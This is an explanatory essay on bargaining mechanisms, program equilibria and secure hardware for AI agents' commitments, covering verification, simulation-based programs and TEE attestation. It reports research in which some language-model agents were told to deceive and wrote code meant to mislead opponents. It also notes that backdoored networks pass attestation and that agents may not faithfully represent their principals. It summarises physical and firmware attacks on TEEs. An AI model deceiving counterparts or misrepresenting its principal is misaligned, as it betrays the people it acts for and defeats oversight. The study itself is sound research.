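As in the coordination game, only one type of each player needs proof, here the reluctant one. In fact, verifying one side is enough. Suppose the seller can prove its cost but the buyer can't prove its value. Then only the buyer's rent has to come out of the surplus, and that rent averages 2, well below the average surplus of 3.5. Prices of 4, 2 and 8 make every worthwhile trade go through. An eager buyer expects 4 whether or not it reports its value honestly, and an eager seller expects 3.

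Verification is worth at most about 0.17 per meeting (3.5 − 3.33) to the two players together. If it costs more than that, they should accept the occasional cancelled trade.

### Signing before anyone knows its valuation

The players can also reach 3.5 without any proof if they commit before they learn their types, when an agreement can impose a small loss on a reluctant type.

Suppose each player pays an entry fee of 0.25 when it signs. The two fees add up to 0.5, the average amount that the outsider had to contribute above. The players can therefore use the outsider's prices and finance the top-up themselves. An eager type expects 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, and a reluctant type expects −0.25. A player that doesn't yet know its type expects (3.75 − 0.25)/2 = 1.75, so it signs.

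With separate fees, someone must hold the money, because the fees are collected at every meeting but the top-up is due only when both players are eager. The players can avoid this by building the fees into prices of 5, 2.5 and 7.5. The seller then always receives exactly what the buyer pays, and each type has the same expected payoff as before. For example, an eager buyer expects (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75 from being honest and 7.5/2 = 3.75 from claiming to be reluctant.

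In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that if players' beliefs about one another don't depend on their own types, some set of payments makes honesty an equilibrium, leads to an efficient decision, and always adds up to zero. Their method pays each player the others' expected benefit from the decision its report leads to. The others fund this payment. A player's own report doesn't change what it owes the others, so the charge gives it no reason to lie. The 1979 formula gives different payments in the trade example, but the prices above have the same three properties. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that players who already know their own type may expect a loss from such a mechanism.

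| Arrangement | Eager type expects | Reluctant type expects | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gain trades with probability 5/8 | 3.125 | 0 | 3.125 |
| Small-gain trades with probability 5/6 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Proven valuations, midpoint prices | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Signed before valuations are known | 3.75 | −0.25 | 3.5 |

Ex ante commitment fails if a reluctant player can leave once it learns its valuation. A penalty of 0.25 for leaving is enough to prevent this if the player has to decide before it hears the other's report. If it can wait until afterwards, the penalty must be 0.5, because a reluctant buyer facing an eager seller would otherwise leave to avoid paying 2.5 for something it values at 2.

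Two companies that trade regularly could sign such an agreement to cover all their future orders, before either knows how much it will value any particular one. AI agents could do the same if their owners fixed the rules when they deployed the agents and entered valuations only later. The arrangement is much less suitable for a single deal, because the two sides usually start bargaining when each already knows its own valuation but not the other's.

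### What is an AI agent's type?

So far, each player has bargained for itself, using its own valuation. An AI agent bargains for a principal, the person or company it represents, and the principal usually tells it the valuation. In the bargaining experiments in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the agent's type is a line stating its reservation price in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the conversation. Erdogan and colleagues also put each agent's private cost or value into its prompt. An experimenter can decide that this number is the agent's true valuation, but outside an experiment the principal chooses what number to enter.

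Suppose an agent can prove what its instructions are, and the devices trade at midpoint prices. A principal that values the item at 10 can tell its agent that the value is 2. The agent then truthfully proves that its instructions contain a 2, and the principal's expected payoff rises from 3 to 4.5. The principal's choice of number is still an unverified report, so the IC condition applies to that report instead.

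Proof of an agent's instructions therefore doesn't restore the 3.5. The best policy the principals can sustain is the one with cancelled trades, which is worth 3.33 and gives them no reason to enter a false valuation.

An agent's type may have to include its mandate, meaning what it is allowed to agree to, as well as its valuation. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) concludes that efficient trade requires both mandates and valuations to be compatible. For example, if a principal values the item at 10 but forbids its agent to spend more than 4, the agent can't accept a price of 5, even if the item costs the seller nothing. A designer who models only the valuations would expect this trade to happen.

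The same paper describes the seller's agent as predicting what the buyer will pay. An agent that predicts well has more information than the prior contains, and this can give an eager type a reason to lie under the policy that trades with probability 5/6. The safer policy, which trades with probability 5/8, may then be worth the loss of about 0.21 in surplus.

Principals also have to trust their own agents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that bargain on behalf of users, concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its principal faithfully. The IC and INTIR checks don't show this either, because they show that a policy is good for players with the valuations the agents act on, which may differ from what the principals want.

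### Which valuations can be checked?

The buyer benefits from understating how much it values the item, and the seller from overstating its costs. Useful evidence must therefore put an upper limit on the buyer's value or a lower limit on the seller's cost. A document showing that the buyer could afford 10 does not rule out that the buyer is understating its value.

Costs are often the easiest to check. A seller can show supplier invoices or payroll records, although it may exaggerate how much of a shared expense belongs to this item. Inventory records help when selling one unit means losing another sale. For example, a seller with one unit left and a firm offer of 8 from someone else gives up 8 by selling to this buyer.

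A buyer can also establish a low value by showing a competing offer. If the buyer can get the same item elsewhere for 2, it has no reason to pay more than 2 here, however useful the item is. The prompts in *Used Car Salesbots?* similarly tell each agent that it can always trade with the market at its reservation price if bargaining fails. Outside an experiment, the seller would have to check that the competing offer is real and that the item is equally good.

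Budgets look easy to verify but are less informative. An agent may be able to prove that its account holds only 2, but if the principal chose that amount, the balance is another report by the principal. It shows what the agent can spend, not what the item is worth to the principal. A budget is better evidence if somebody else set it for other reasons, or if the principal could not easily add to it.

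Much of what determines a buyer's valuation, such as taste, urgency, and private expectations of profit, leaves no record. No check of an agent's code or accounts can establish these factors, so a policy that depends on them must either satisfy the IC condition or bind the parties before they know their valuations.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* stresses that verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint from cheap talk only inside a clearly defined boundary. For example, an audit of one subsidiary's costs would not show a discount that the supplier pays to the parent company.

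### When two agents commit to different fair prices

Suppose both players can prove their valuations and both developers want to be fair. The buyer's developer chooses midpoint prices of 5, 1 and 9, because they split every gain equally. The seller's developer prefers 5, 2 and 8, because these stay as close to a single price of 5 as the players' valuations allow. Both rules are efficient and treat buyer and seller alike. Their prices for the small-gain trades differ by only 1.

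If each device recognises only its own rule, the devices treat each other as deviators and refuse to trade. The players lose the whole 3.5. They miss even the trade worth 10, although the two rules agree on its price. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore consider it important either to coordinate on a target beforehand or to be flexible about which target to accept.

The problem remains when valuations are unverifiable. Any probabilities x and y that add up to 5/3 are equally efficient, but an eager buyer expects 4x and an eager seller expects 4y. If x is 1 and y is 2/3, the eager buyer gets 4 and the eager seller gets about 2.67. If x is 2/3 and y is 1, the buyer gets about 2.67 and the seller gets 4.

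A device that accepts every efficient rule isn't a good solution, because the other player will then submit its favorite. The devices could instead toss a coin between two proposals if both fall within a range that the developers agreed on in advance, but agreeing on a range is itself a form of coordination.

As in the war example, a milder response to a mismatch limits the damage. The devices could offer to trade at a fixed price of 5. Two eager players would still trade, preserving an average surplus of 2.5. Nobody would cause a mismatch on purpose, because an eager type expects only 2.5 from the fallback and at least 3 under either developer's rule, while a reluctant type expects 0 from the fallback and no less under either rule. The fallback has to pass the same INTIR check as any other punishment, so a price of 2 would not work. An eager buyer would expect 4 from it and would deliberately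 submit a rule that didn't match.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) also recommends a default for cases without an explicit agreement, such as an equal division of the surplus. Its players know each other's payoffs and, before they act, can promise payments that depend on the outcome. Jackson and Wilkie had earlier shown that a single round of unlimited promises can make outcomes worse, because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour. Geffner and colleagues instead let players promise small, capped amounts over many rounds, continuing only while everyone agrees. From almost any starting equilibrium, the players can then reach any division of the maximum total payoff that makes them all better off.

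They leave open whether this works when players have private information, since most of their constructions rely on known payoffs. The trade example limits what an extension could achieve. Players who already know their valuations, can't prove them, and are free to refuse can't average more than 10/3 in any equilibrium, however many rounds of promises they exchange.

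## Writing the devices as programs that read each other

Two developers who want nearly the same outcome can lose all of it if their devices don't recognise each other, as happened with the two fair pricing rules. Most of the devices described so far check only whether the other device is the agreed one. A computer program can also run another program and respond to what that program does.

### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

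Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's text. This is possible because a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Two players who submit this program get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. With more players, the program also stores a punishment against each of them and uses it on anyone whose program differs. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any payoffs players can reach with independent lotteries, as long as everyone gets at least their minmax payoff.

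Requiring the programs' texts to match works badly between independently written agents. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium*, adding spaces to a program's text makes it count as a different program. Two developers who wrote the same idea differently would each get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

A program could instead cooperate whenever it can prove that the other program will cooperate. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, whereas running the network is much easier.

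### Running the other program instead of comparing texts

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

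If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another one inside it. But every level has a probability ε of ending the chain, so the chance of going more than k levels deep is (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. At ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 program runs on average. The innermost run cooperates and each run above it copies the action of the run below, so two copies of the program always cooperate.

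Suppose a deviator's program cooperates with probability x. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the deviator expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If ε is below 1/2, this is highest at x = 1, where it equals 2. A program that always defects gets only 1.1 at ε = 0.05.

Only the other program's behaviour now matters, not its wording. However, Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview, discusses how to avoid this.

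### Why more players and hidden types cause trouble

With three players, the obvious extension is to run both of the other programs. Each run can then start two more, and the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates outright, or if both of the runs it starts halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most the smaller solution, which is about 5% at ε = 0.05. A program could simulate one randomly chosen opponent, but it might then be unable to tell who deviated first, because an opponent that defects in the simulation may only be punishing someone else.

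Private information causes a different problem. A program can end the chain in the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating, because cooperation is always the same action. But in the two-type coordination game, the agreed action depends on both players' types, so a program can't cooperate outright before it learns the other player's type.

### DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, step by step

DiGiovanni and Clifton address both problems with a program that can run in two ways. An act call returns an action, and a disclose call returns a list of the players who may learn the program owner's type. They aim to implement their result that verified, conditional disclosure can sustain every payoff that is feasible and INTIR.

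The players' real actions come from act calls at level 1. Calls made from level 1 are at level 2, and so on. A shared device draws a random number U_L between 0 and 1 for each level L, and every call at that level can read U_L and U_(L+1). The device doesn't reveal L, because a program that could read L could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

An act call at level L works as follows:

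1. If U_(L+1) is at least ε, run every other player's disclose call. If any of them withholds its owner's type from anyone, punish.
2. If they all disclose and U_L is below ε, play the agreed action without further checks.
3. If they all disclose but U_L is at least ε, run every other player's act call as well. Play the agreed action if all of them return theirs, and punish otherwise.
4. If U_(L+1) is below ε, replace steps 1 to 3 with a shorter check. Run a truncated version of each disclose call, which stops as soon as it tries to call another program. Play the agreed action if all of them still disclose, and punish otherwise.

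A disclose call at level L follows different rules:

1. If U_L is below ε, disclose to everyone at once.
2. Otherwise, run every other player's disclose and act calls. If they all disclose to everyone and return their agreed actions, disclose to everyone.
3. If not, decide separately for each player. Disclose to a player only if that player discloses in return and either its act call returns a punishment or U_(L+1) is below ε.

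The last rule lets punishers share their types with each other, which they may need to do to punish effectively. The rule covers the case where U_(L+1) is below ε, because a fellow punisher's simulated act call may then return the agreed action instead of a punishment.

The shared random numbers keep the programs from calling each other forever. They make all the calls on a level stop together, however many there are. If each call drew its own number, a level would end the process only if all its calls drew low numbers, and the number of calls grows exponentially. With shared numbers, two low numbers in a row are enough to end a run between copies, which eventually happens with probability 1.

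Truncation protects this result against deviators, whose disclose calls could otherwise start new simulations where the process should end. It does not affect copies, because whenever it applies, their disclose calls return yes without calling anything.

However, truncation can hurt an honest program written by someone else. If that program always runs a check before disclosing, truncation cuts it off whenever U_2 is below ε, or in 5% of runs at ε = 0.05, and the other player punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept this loss of robustness to make the programs halt.

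### One run with two copies and one with a deviator

In the war example, suppose country 2 is strong and has a weak point whose location only it knows. Under the agreement, country 1 offers it 0.62 of the territory and doesn't attack the weak point, and country 2 accepts. Country 1 has no private information, so its disclose call only has to return yes. Let ε be 0.1 and the shared random numbers be 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.07.

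If both countries submit the program, country 2's action is computed like this:

1. Its act call at level 1 finds that U_2 = 0.35 is above ε, so it runs country 1's disclose call at level 2.
2. That call can't disclose at once, because U_2 is above ε. It runs country 2's disclose and act calls at level 3.
3. The disclose call at level 3 returns yes immediately, because U_3 = 0.04 is below ε. The act call finds that U_4 = 0.07 is also below ε, so it runs only a truncated disclose call at level 4. This returns yes, and the act call returns "accept".
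4. Country 1's disclose call at level 2 therefore returns yes.
5. Since U_1 = 0.62 is above ε, country 2's program also runs country 1's act call at level 2. U_3 is below ε, so this call needs only a truncated disclose call and returns the agreed offer without an attack.
6. Country 2 accepts.

Country 1's act call goes through the same steps with the roles reversed, and makes the agreed offer.

Suppose country 1 submits a different program. Its disclose call always returns yes. Its act call runs country 2's disclose call. If that call returns yes, country 1 makes the agreed offer but also attacks the weak point. If it returns no, country 1 offers only 0.2.

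With the same random numbers, country 2's program runs country 1's disclose call and gets a yes. It then runs country 1's act call, which returns an attack, so country 2 fights. Country 1's act call runs country 2's disclose call at level 2. That disclose call also finds the planned attack and would normally withhold country 2's type. But U_3 is below ε and country 1 has disclosed, so the last disclosure rule applies and country 1 learns where the weak point is.

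Country 1 fights and attacks the right place, which gives it 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 instead of the agreed 0.38. The deviation leaves country 1 worse off in this run, but country 2's secret still gets out. If U_2 had been below ε, country 2 would have disclosed and accepted without checking for an attack, and country 1 would have got 0.48.

### How much a deviator can gain

A deviator that discloses can escape punishment only if U_1 or U_2 is below ε, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)². Let u be the largest payoff in the game and x the deviator's payoff under the agreement. If it gets at most u when it escapes and at most x when it doesn't, its expected payoff is at most

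(1 − (1 − ε)²)u + (1 − ε)²x.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use this to show that no player gains more than

δ = u((1 − ε)^−2 − 1)

by submitting another program. This last step requires x not to be negative. In a game with losses, one can first add a constant to all payoffs, but this also raises u.

| ε | δ as a share of u | δ in the coordination game (u = 3) | Average number of levels before two low numbers in a row |
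|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.06 | 10,100 |
| 0.05 | 10.8% | 0.32 | 420 |
| 0.10 | 23.5% | 0.70 | 110 |

A smaller ε leaves less to gain from deviating but requires deeper simulations. The number of calls multiplies from level to level, so even 110 levels would be impossible to run naively. Cooper and colleagues solve this for similar programs by storing the result of each call and reusing it. The same method should work here, because repeated calls to the same program on the same level use the same random numbers.

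The bound is often pessimistic. In the coordination game at p = 0.7, type n gets 1.7 from the agreement and 0.75 when punished. Even if it got 3 whenever it escaped punishment, deviating at ε = 0.1 would be worth at most 0.19 × 3 + 0.81 × 0.75, or about 1.18. Type g already gets 3 and can't gain by deviating. In the trade example, a deviator also gains nothing from an unconditionally cooperative partner, because they trade only if both name the same price.

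### What a deviator can learn by running the program

In other games, the bound can be too optimistic. INTIR limits a deviator's payoff only if the deviator doesn't know the punishers' types. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their program may disclose its owner's type even while it punishes, but the proof in their 2022 version doesn't account for what the deviator could gain from learning that type.

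A variant of the guessing game shows how large that gain can be. Suppose a player gets 2 for guessing its counterpart's type correctly and 0 for guessing wrongly, whatever the counterpart does. Under the agreement, the player doesn't guess and gets 1.5. This satisfies INTIR, because an uninformed guess gets only 1 on average. Suppose also that the counterpart's agreed action depends on its type.

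A deviator's program can always disclose, and can run nested simulations until it reaches a random number below ε. At that level, the counterpart's act call returns the agreed action without checking what the deviator does. The action reveals the type, so the deviator guesses correctly and gets 2 in every run. It gains 0.5, although δ is only 0.04 at ε = 0.01. Making ε smaller doesn't help, since the deviator's program can search deeper.

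The theorem therefore needs an additional assumption. Either a deviator must gain nothing from knowing the others' types, as in the coordination game and the trade example, or something must stop the results of simulations from influencing the deviator's real action.

### Keeping private data out of readable code

A deviator may be able to learn a player's type by reading that player's program, without running it. If a buyer's code contains the line "value = 10", a seller who reads it can hold out for a price near 10 without committing to anything.

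DiGiovanni and Clifton propose showing only the strategy and keeping the private data separate. This assumes that every type uses the same strategy code, because a program with instructions only for type g reveals that its owner is of type g, even if the data stay hidden. The other side must also be able to confirm that the hidden module contains the true type and that the published code controls the agent. Neural networks may not meet these conditions, because their parameters may not cleanly separate strategy from private information.

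In their other proposal, copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed box and report only the resulting actions and disclosures. This assumes that both sides trust the box and that the copies match the agents outside. The box must also detect information that a device has refused to disclose, which is hard if an ordinary action can reveal it. In the guessing game, for example, the report "guess left" is a valid action that also reveals the counterpart's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptographic methods to compute a joint result without revealing the inputs, might help build such a system. Trusted hardware is another option.

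### Simulation without a shared device

DiGiovanni and Clifton's program needs a device that monitors the depth of each call. Cooper and colleagues (AAAI 2025) removed this requirement by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then runs all the programs for each of those rounds, giving them shortened sequences so that they start from earlier rounds, and chooses its action based on the resulting history.

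With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minmax payoff. The players can generate the randomness themselves by each writing a random seed into their program and combining the seeds, much as in a jointly controlled lottery. Without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

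Cooper and colleagues also note that DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs read the probabilities with which other programs choose their actions. This matters because a single simulated action can hide a deviation. In one of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. The goal is for player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, which leaves player 2 with $2.

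Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything a quarter of the time, the simulation fails to show this three times in four. Player 2 then expects

3/4 × (3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6) = $2.25,

so cheating pays. If player 1 instead runs the program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return $4, player 2's expected payoff falls to about $1.69. No other probability of cheating gets it more than $2 either.

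These results cover only games in which everyone knows the payoffs, so they don't show how the programs should disclose private types.

### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs of this kind. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that randomise, which is a concern because ε-grounded programs have to randomise.

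In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game against each other. Over ten stages, they could revise their programs after seeing the opponent's code. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code meant to mislead their opponents, but didn't earn much more than those opponents.

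Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

These results are weak evidence about one-shot commitments. The programs played ten rounds, so they could cooperate by responding to past moves without reading any code. They analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat.

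DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that neural networks could learn the parts of their program that choose actions, as Hutter had tried with simpler ε-grounded programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that Hutter's agents, which could see each other's strategies, didn't learn to cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments don't include private types either. The agents know the payoffs and can read all of each other's code, so the experiments don't test whether an agent can prove its valuation to a committed partner while hiding it from everyone else.

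## Running AI agents' commitments in secure hardware

The programs in the previous section bind their owners only if each owner runs the program it showed to the other side, and they keep a type secret only if nobody can inspect them while they run. An ordinary computer guarantees neither, because whoever controls it can read an agent's memory, change its code, or switch it off. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor shields even from the computer's operator. TEEs are commercially available and provide some, but not all, of what the theory assumes.

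### Isolation and attestation

Cloud providers run their customers' software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share a physical server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read everything they do. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one widely used TEE prevents this. To isolate each virtual machine, the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and hardware checks detect attempts to swap memory pages or replay old ones.

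The other part is attestation, which proves to a remote party which code is running. A security processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of the software that a virtual machine starts with and signs a report containing the fingerprint. Before handing over any private data, the other party can check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

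Language models can run under this kind of protection. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which it slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

With attestation, one agent's commitment can depend on another's. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents attach a fingerprint of their whole software configuration to their messages so that others can check it before cooperating. But a fingerprint identifies only an exact copy, so it has the same weakness as Tennenholtz's programs. The two sides can avoid this problem by running one public program and entering their valuations as data after it has started, which also keeps them out of the fingerprint.

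### What attestation leaves open

Asad and colleagues stress that a fingerprint establishes a program's identity, not its behaviour. If the program contains a backdoor, the report will still correctly identify the program. This matters especially for neural networks, because someone can know exactly which network is running without knowing whether it will keep an agreement.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes checking each action instead of predicting the agent's behaviour. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that its next action respects a contract, and a small checker carries out the action only if the proof is correct. In one example, the contract caps the agent's spending at 2,000 and lets it disclose information only to a consulate. If the checker ran inside a TEE, the other side could verify the contract without understanding the network.

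A TEE also can't guarantee that a program keeps running. The hypervisor can shut down a virtual machine at any time, which weakens threats that the program's owner would rather not carry out. This does no harm in the trade example, because the punishment is to refuse to trade, and a program that is shut down doesn't trade either. In the war example, the punishment is to fight, and a country that hosts its own agent could shut it down instead of fighting.

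The hardware can bind only the actions that the program itself performs, such as releasing a payment or a decryption key. It can't stop a country that has learned about a weak point from attacking it.

### Attacks by the machine's operator

Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company that runs the hypervisor, but relies on whoever houses the server not to attack it physically. In the cloud, the same company usually does both.

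*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between the memory modules and their slots. The attacks work because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes a similar device built from $159 worth of parts. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, an attacker can use this to give its own virtual machine the fingerprint of a legitimate one, so that the attacker's machine passes attestation. The attacker needs a single brief visit to the server and controls everything else through software.

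Two attacks made public in November 2026 do not require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) explains how a malicious operator can redirect the AMD security processor's reads and writes to a device they control. The start-up checks then pass even though critical memory protections were never set up. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and could also fake its attestation report. They tested one processor model. AMD planned to send server makers platform firmware in December to protect against Mior.

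*SKYFALL* describes the other attack, which reads data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache. The attack recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a client can also verify a genuine server through attestation but end up sending its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

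Under Sakurai's remedy, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages. Checking the certificate shows who manages the machine and adds about five milliseconds. The certificate doesn't protect against the organisation's own staff.

The choice of host therefore matters in a negotiation. If the buyer runs the server on which the seller's agent reveals a secret, the buyer is in the position these attacks require. A host with no interest in the secret is safer, and several independent hosts are safer still if no single one holds the whole secret.

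### Selling an idea without giving it away

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that ideas are hard to sell because a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. This problem is called Arrow's paradox. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using TEEs and AI agents as a substitute for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

In the model, a seller has an idea worth ω to a buyer who can invest in it. Only the seller knows ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the buyer, the seller can make only αω from the idea, where α is at most 1. Suppose the seller reveals a part worth d. If the buyer pays a price P, the buyer gets d − P and the seller gets P + α(ω − d). If the buyer takes the part without paying, the buyer gets d and the seller gets α(ω − d). The buyer always prefers not to pay, so the seller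 reveals nothing and gets αω, while the buyer gets 0.

With a TEE, the sale works as follows:

1. Both players hand the negotiation to agents inside the hardware. If either refuses, there is no sale.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea.
3. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate a price.
4. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes everything.

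The sale creates a gain of ω − αω. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split this gain equally, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The seller therefore gets

αω + (1 − α)ω/2 = ω(1 + α)/2,

and the buyer gets ω(1 − α)/2. For example, suppose ω is 0.8 and α is 0.5. Without the hardware, the seller gets 0.4 and the buyer nothing. With it, the seller gets 0.6 and the buyer 0.2.

The seller can't gain by withholding part of the idea, because it gets a share (1 + α)/2 of whatever it reveals and only α of whatever it keeps. It also can't exaggerate, because the model assumes that nobody can show more than they have. This assumption takes the place of verification. In practice, the buyer's agent has to judge what the idea is worth, and attestation doesn't help with that.

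The seller could instead prove selected facts about the idea cryptographically, without revealing the idea itself. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer might not know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who learns only that a product can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift but receive an elephant.

### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

A provider may be tempted to break into its own hardware. To guard against this, the players can divide the secret among several providers so that any k of them can reconstruct it, but any group of fewer than k learns nothing about it.

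Suppose k providers collude. Each break-in has an independent probability p of leaving evidence that somebody finds, and one discovery exposes the whole group. The group therefore stays hidden with probability (1 − p)^k. If it does, each member gets ω/k. If it doesn't, each pays a penalty C. Colluding doesn't pay if

(1 − p)^k · ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] · C,

or equivalently

ω ≤ kC · [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

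For k = 3 and p = 0.5, the group stays hidden one time in eight, so the limit is 3 × (7/8)/(1/8) = 21 times the penalty.

Stephenson and colleagues state the same final threshold, but it doesn't follow from the inequality they use to derive it. That inequality uses p^k as the probability of discovery, as if the group would be discovered only if all k break-ins left evidence. It would imply a limit of only 0.43C, and adding providers would make the secret less safe.

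The threshold also assumes that providers who are caught gain nothing from the secret. But nobody can make them forget it, which is the problem Arrow identified. If they keep its full value and pay the penalty, the limit falls from 21C to about 2.6C.

| Providers needed | Probability of discovery | Limit if caught providers gain nothing | Limit if they keep the secret's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | C | 0.5C |
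| 2 | 0.75 | 6C | 1.5C |
| 3 | 0.875 | 21C | 2.6C |

A detection probability of 0.5 is also generous. Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate it at 0.005 per provider and assume that larger conspiracies are easier to notice, so the probability of discovering three colluders is about 0.044. They value each provider's penalty at $7.5 billion, assuming it would lose all its future business in confidential computing. With these figures, the providers could protect a secret worth at most about $1 billion.

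At such low probabilities, halving the chance of discovery roughly halves the limit. An attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues could make discovery less likely. After reading a protected machine's memory, the attack can restore the original contents, and the machine keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

If an idea is worth more than the limit but can be divided, the seller can reveal only the part that the hardware can protect. With ω = 0.8, α = 0.5 and a limit of 0.5, the seller gets 0.375 for that part and 0.15 from the rest. The total, 0.525, is more than the 0.4 it would get alone.

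### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that misjudges the price by a random amount, too low as often as too high. Two safeguards limit the damage. The seller's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share, and the buyer's agent can't spend more than a fixed budget, equal to the seller's share of the best possible idea.

The budget cap lets the buyer tolerate larger errors. Suppose the seller's share is 0.6 and errors are equally likely to be anywhere from −E to E. The buyer loses money on average once E exceeds 0.4 without the cap, but only once E exceeds 0.6 with it. The paper's calculation for still larger errors, up to twice the seller's share, is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because the buyer then profits only if the seller's share is below 6/11. Since that share is (1 + α)/2, the idea must be worth less than a tenth as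 much to the seller alone.

Even when errors are tiny, half of all deals fail, because half of all errors are negative and the seller's agent rejects every offer below the acceptance threshold. This doesn't fit Stephenson and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards preserve most of the gains. A slightly lower threshold would save most of these deals when errors are small, since the seller gains from any price above αω. The reduction has to be small, though, or the buyer will instruct its agent to underpay.

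### Committing to forget

The NDAI design shows the idea only to the buyer's agent, not to the buyer. Schlegel and Sun study the more general case in which a player itself sees the information and can then commit to forget it, which they call conditional recall. They add one optional move to an ordinary game. A player who makes it can no longer distinguish some situations that it could before. The move doesn't change anyone's payoffs directly, but the other players see it and can respond.

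In their version of Arrow's paradox, the buyer pays a third party before inspecting the information. If the buyer likes it, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer gets the money back only after forgetting what it saw. The buyer can also require the seller to forget the information after a sale, so the seller can't sell it again.

Forgetting can also keep a buyer's valuation private in later deals. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers the first day will charge more on the second if the customer bought. The customer expects this and buys less readily, so the shop charges only 0.3 on the first day. On the second day it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. It earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shop that forgets the customer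 charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average over the two days.

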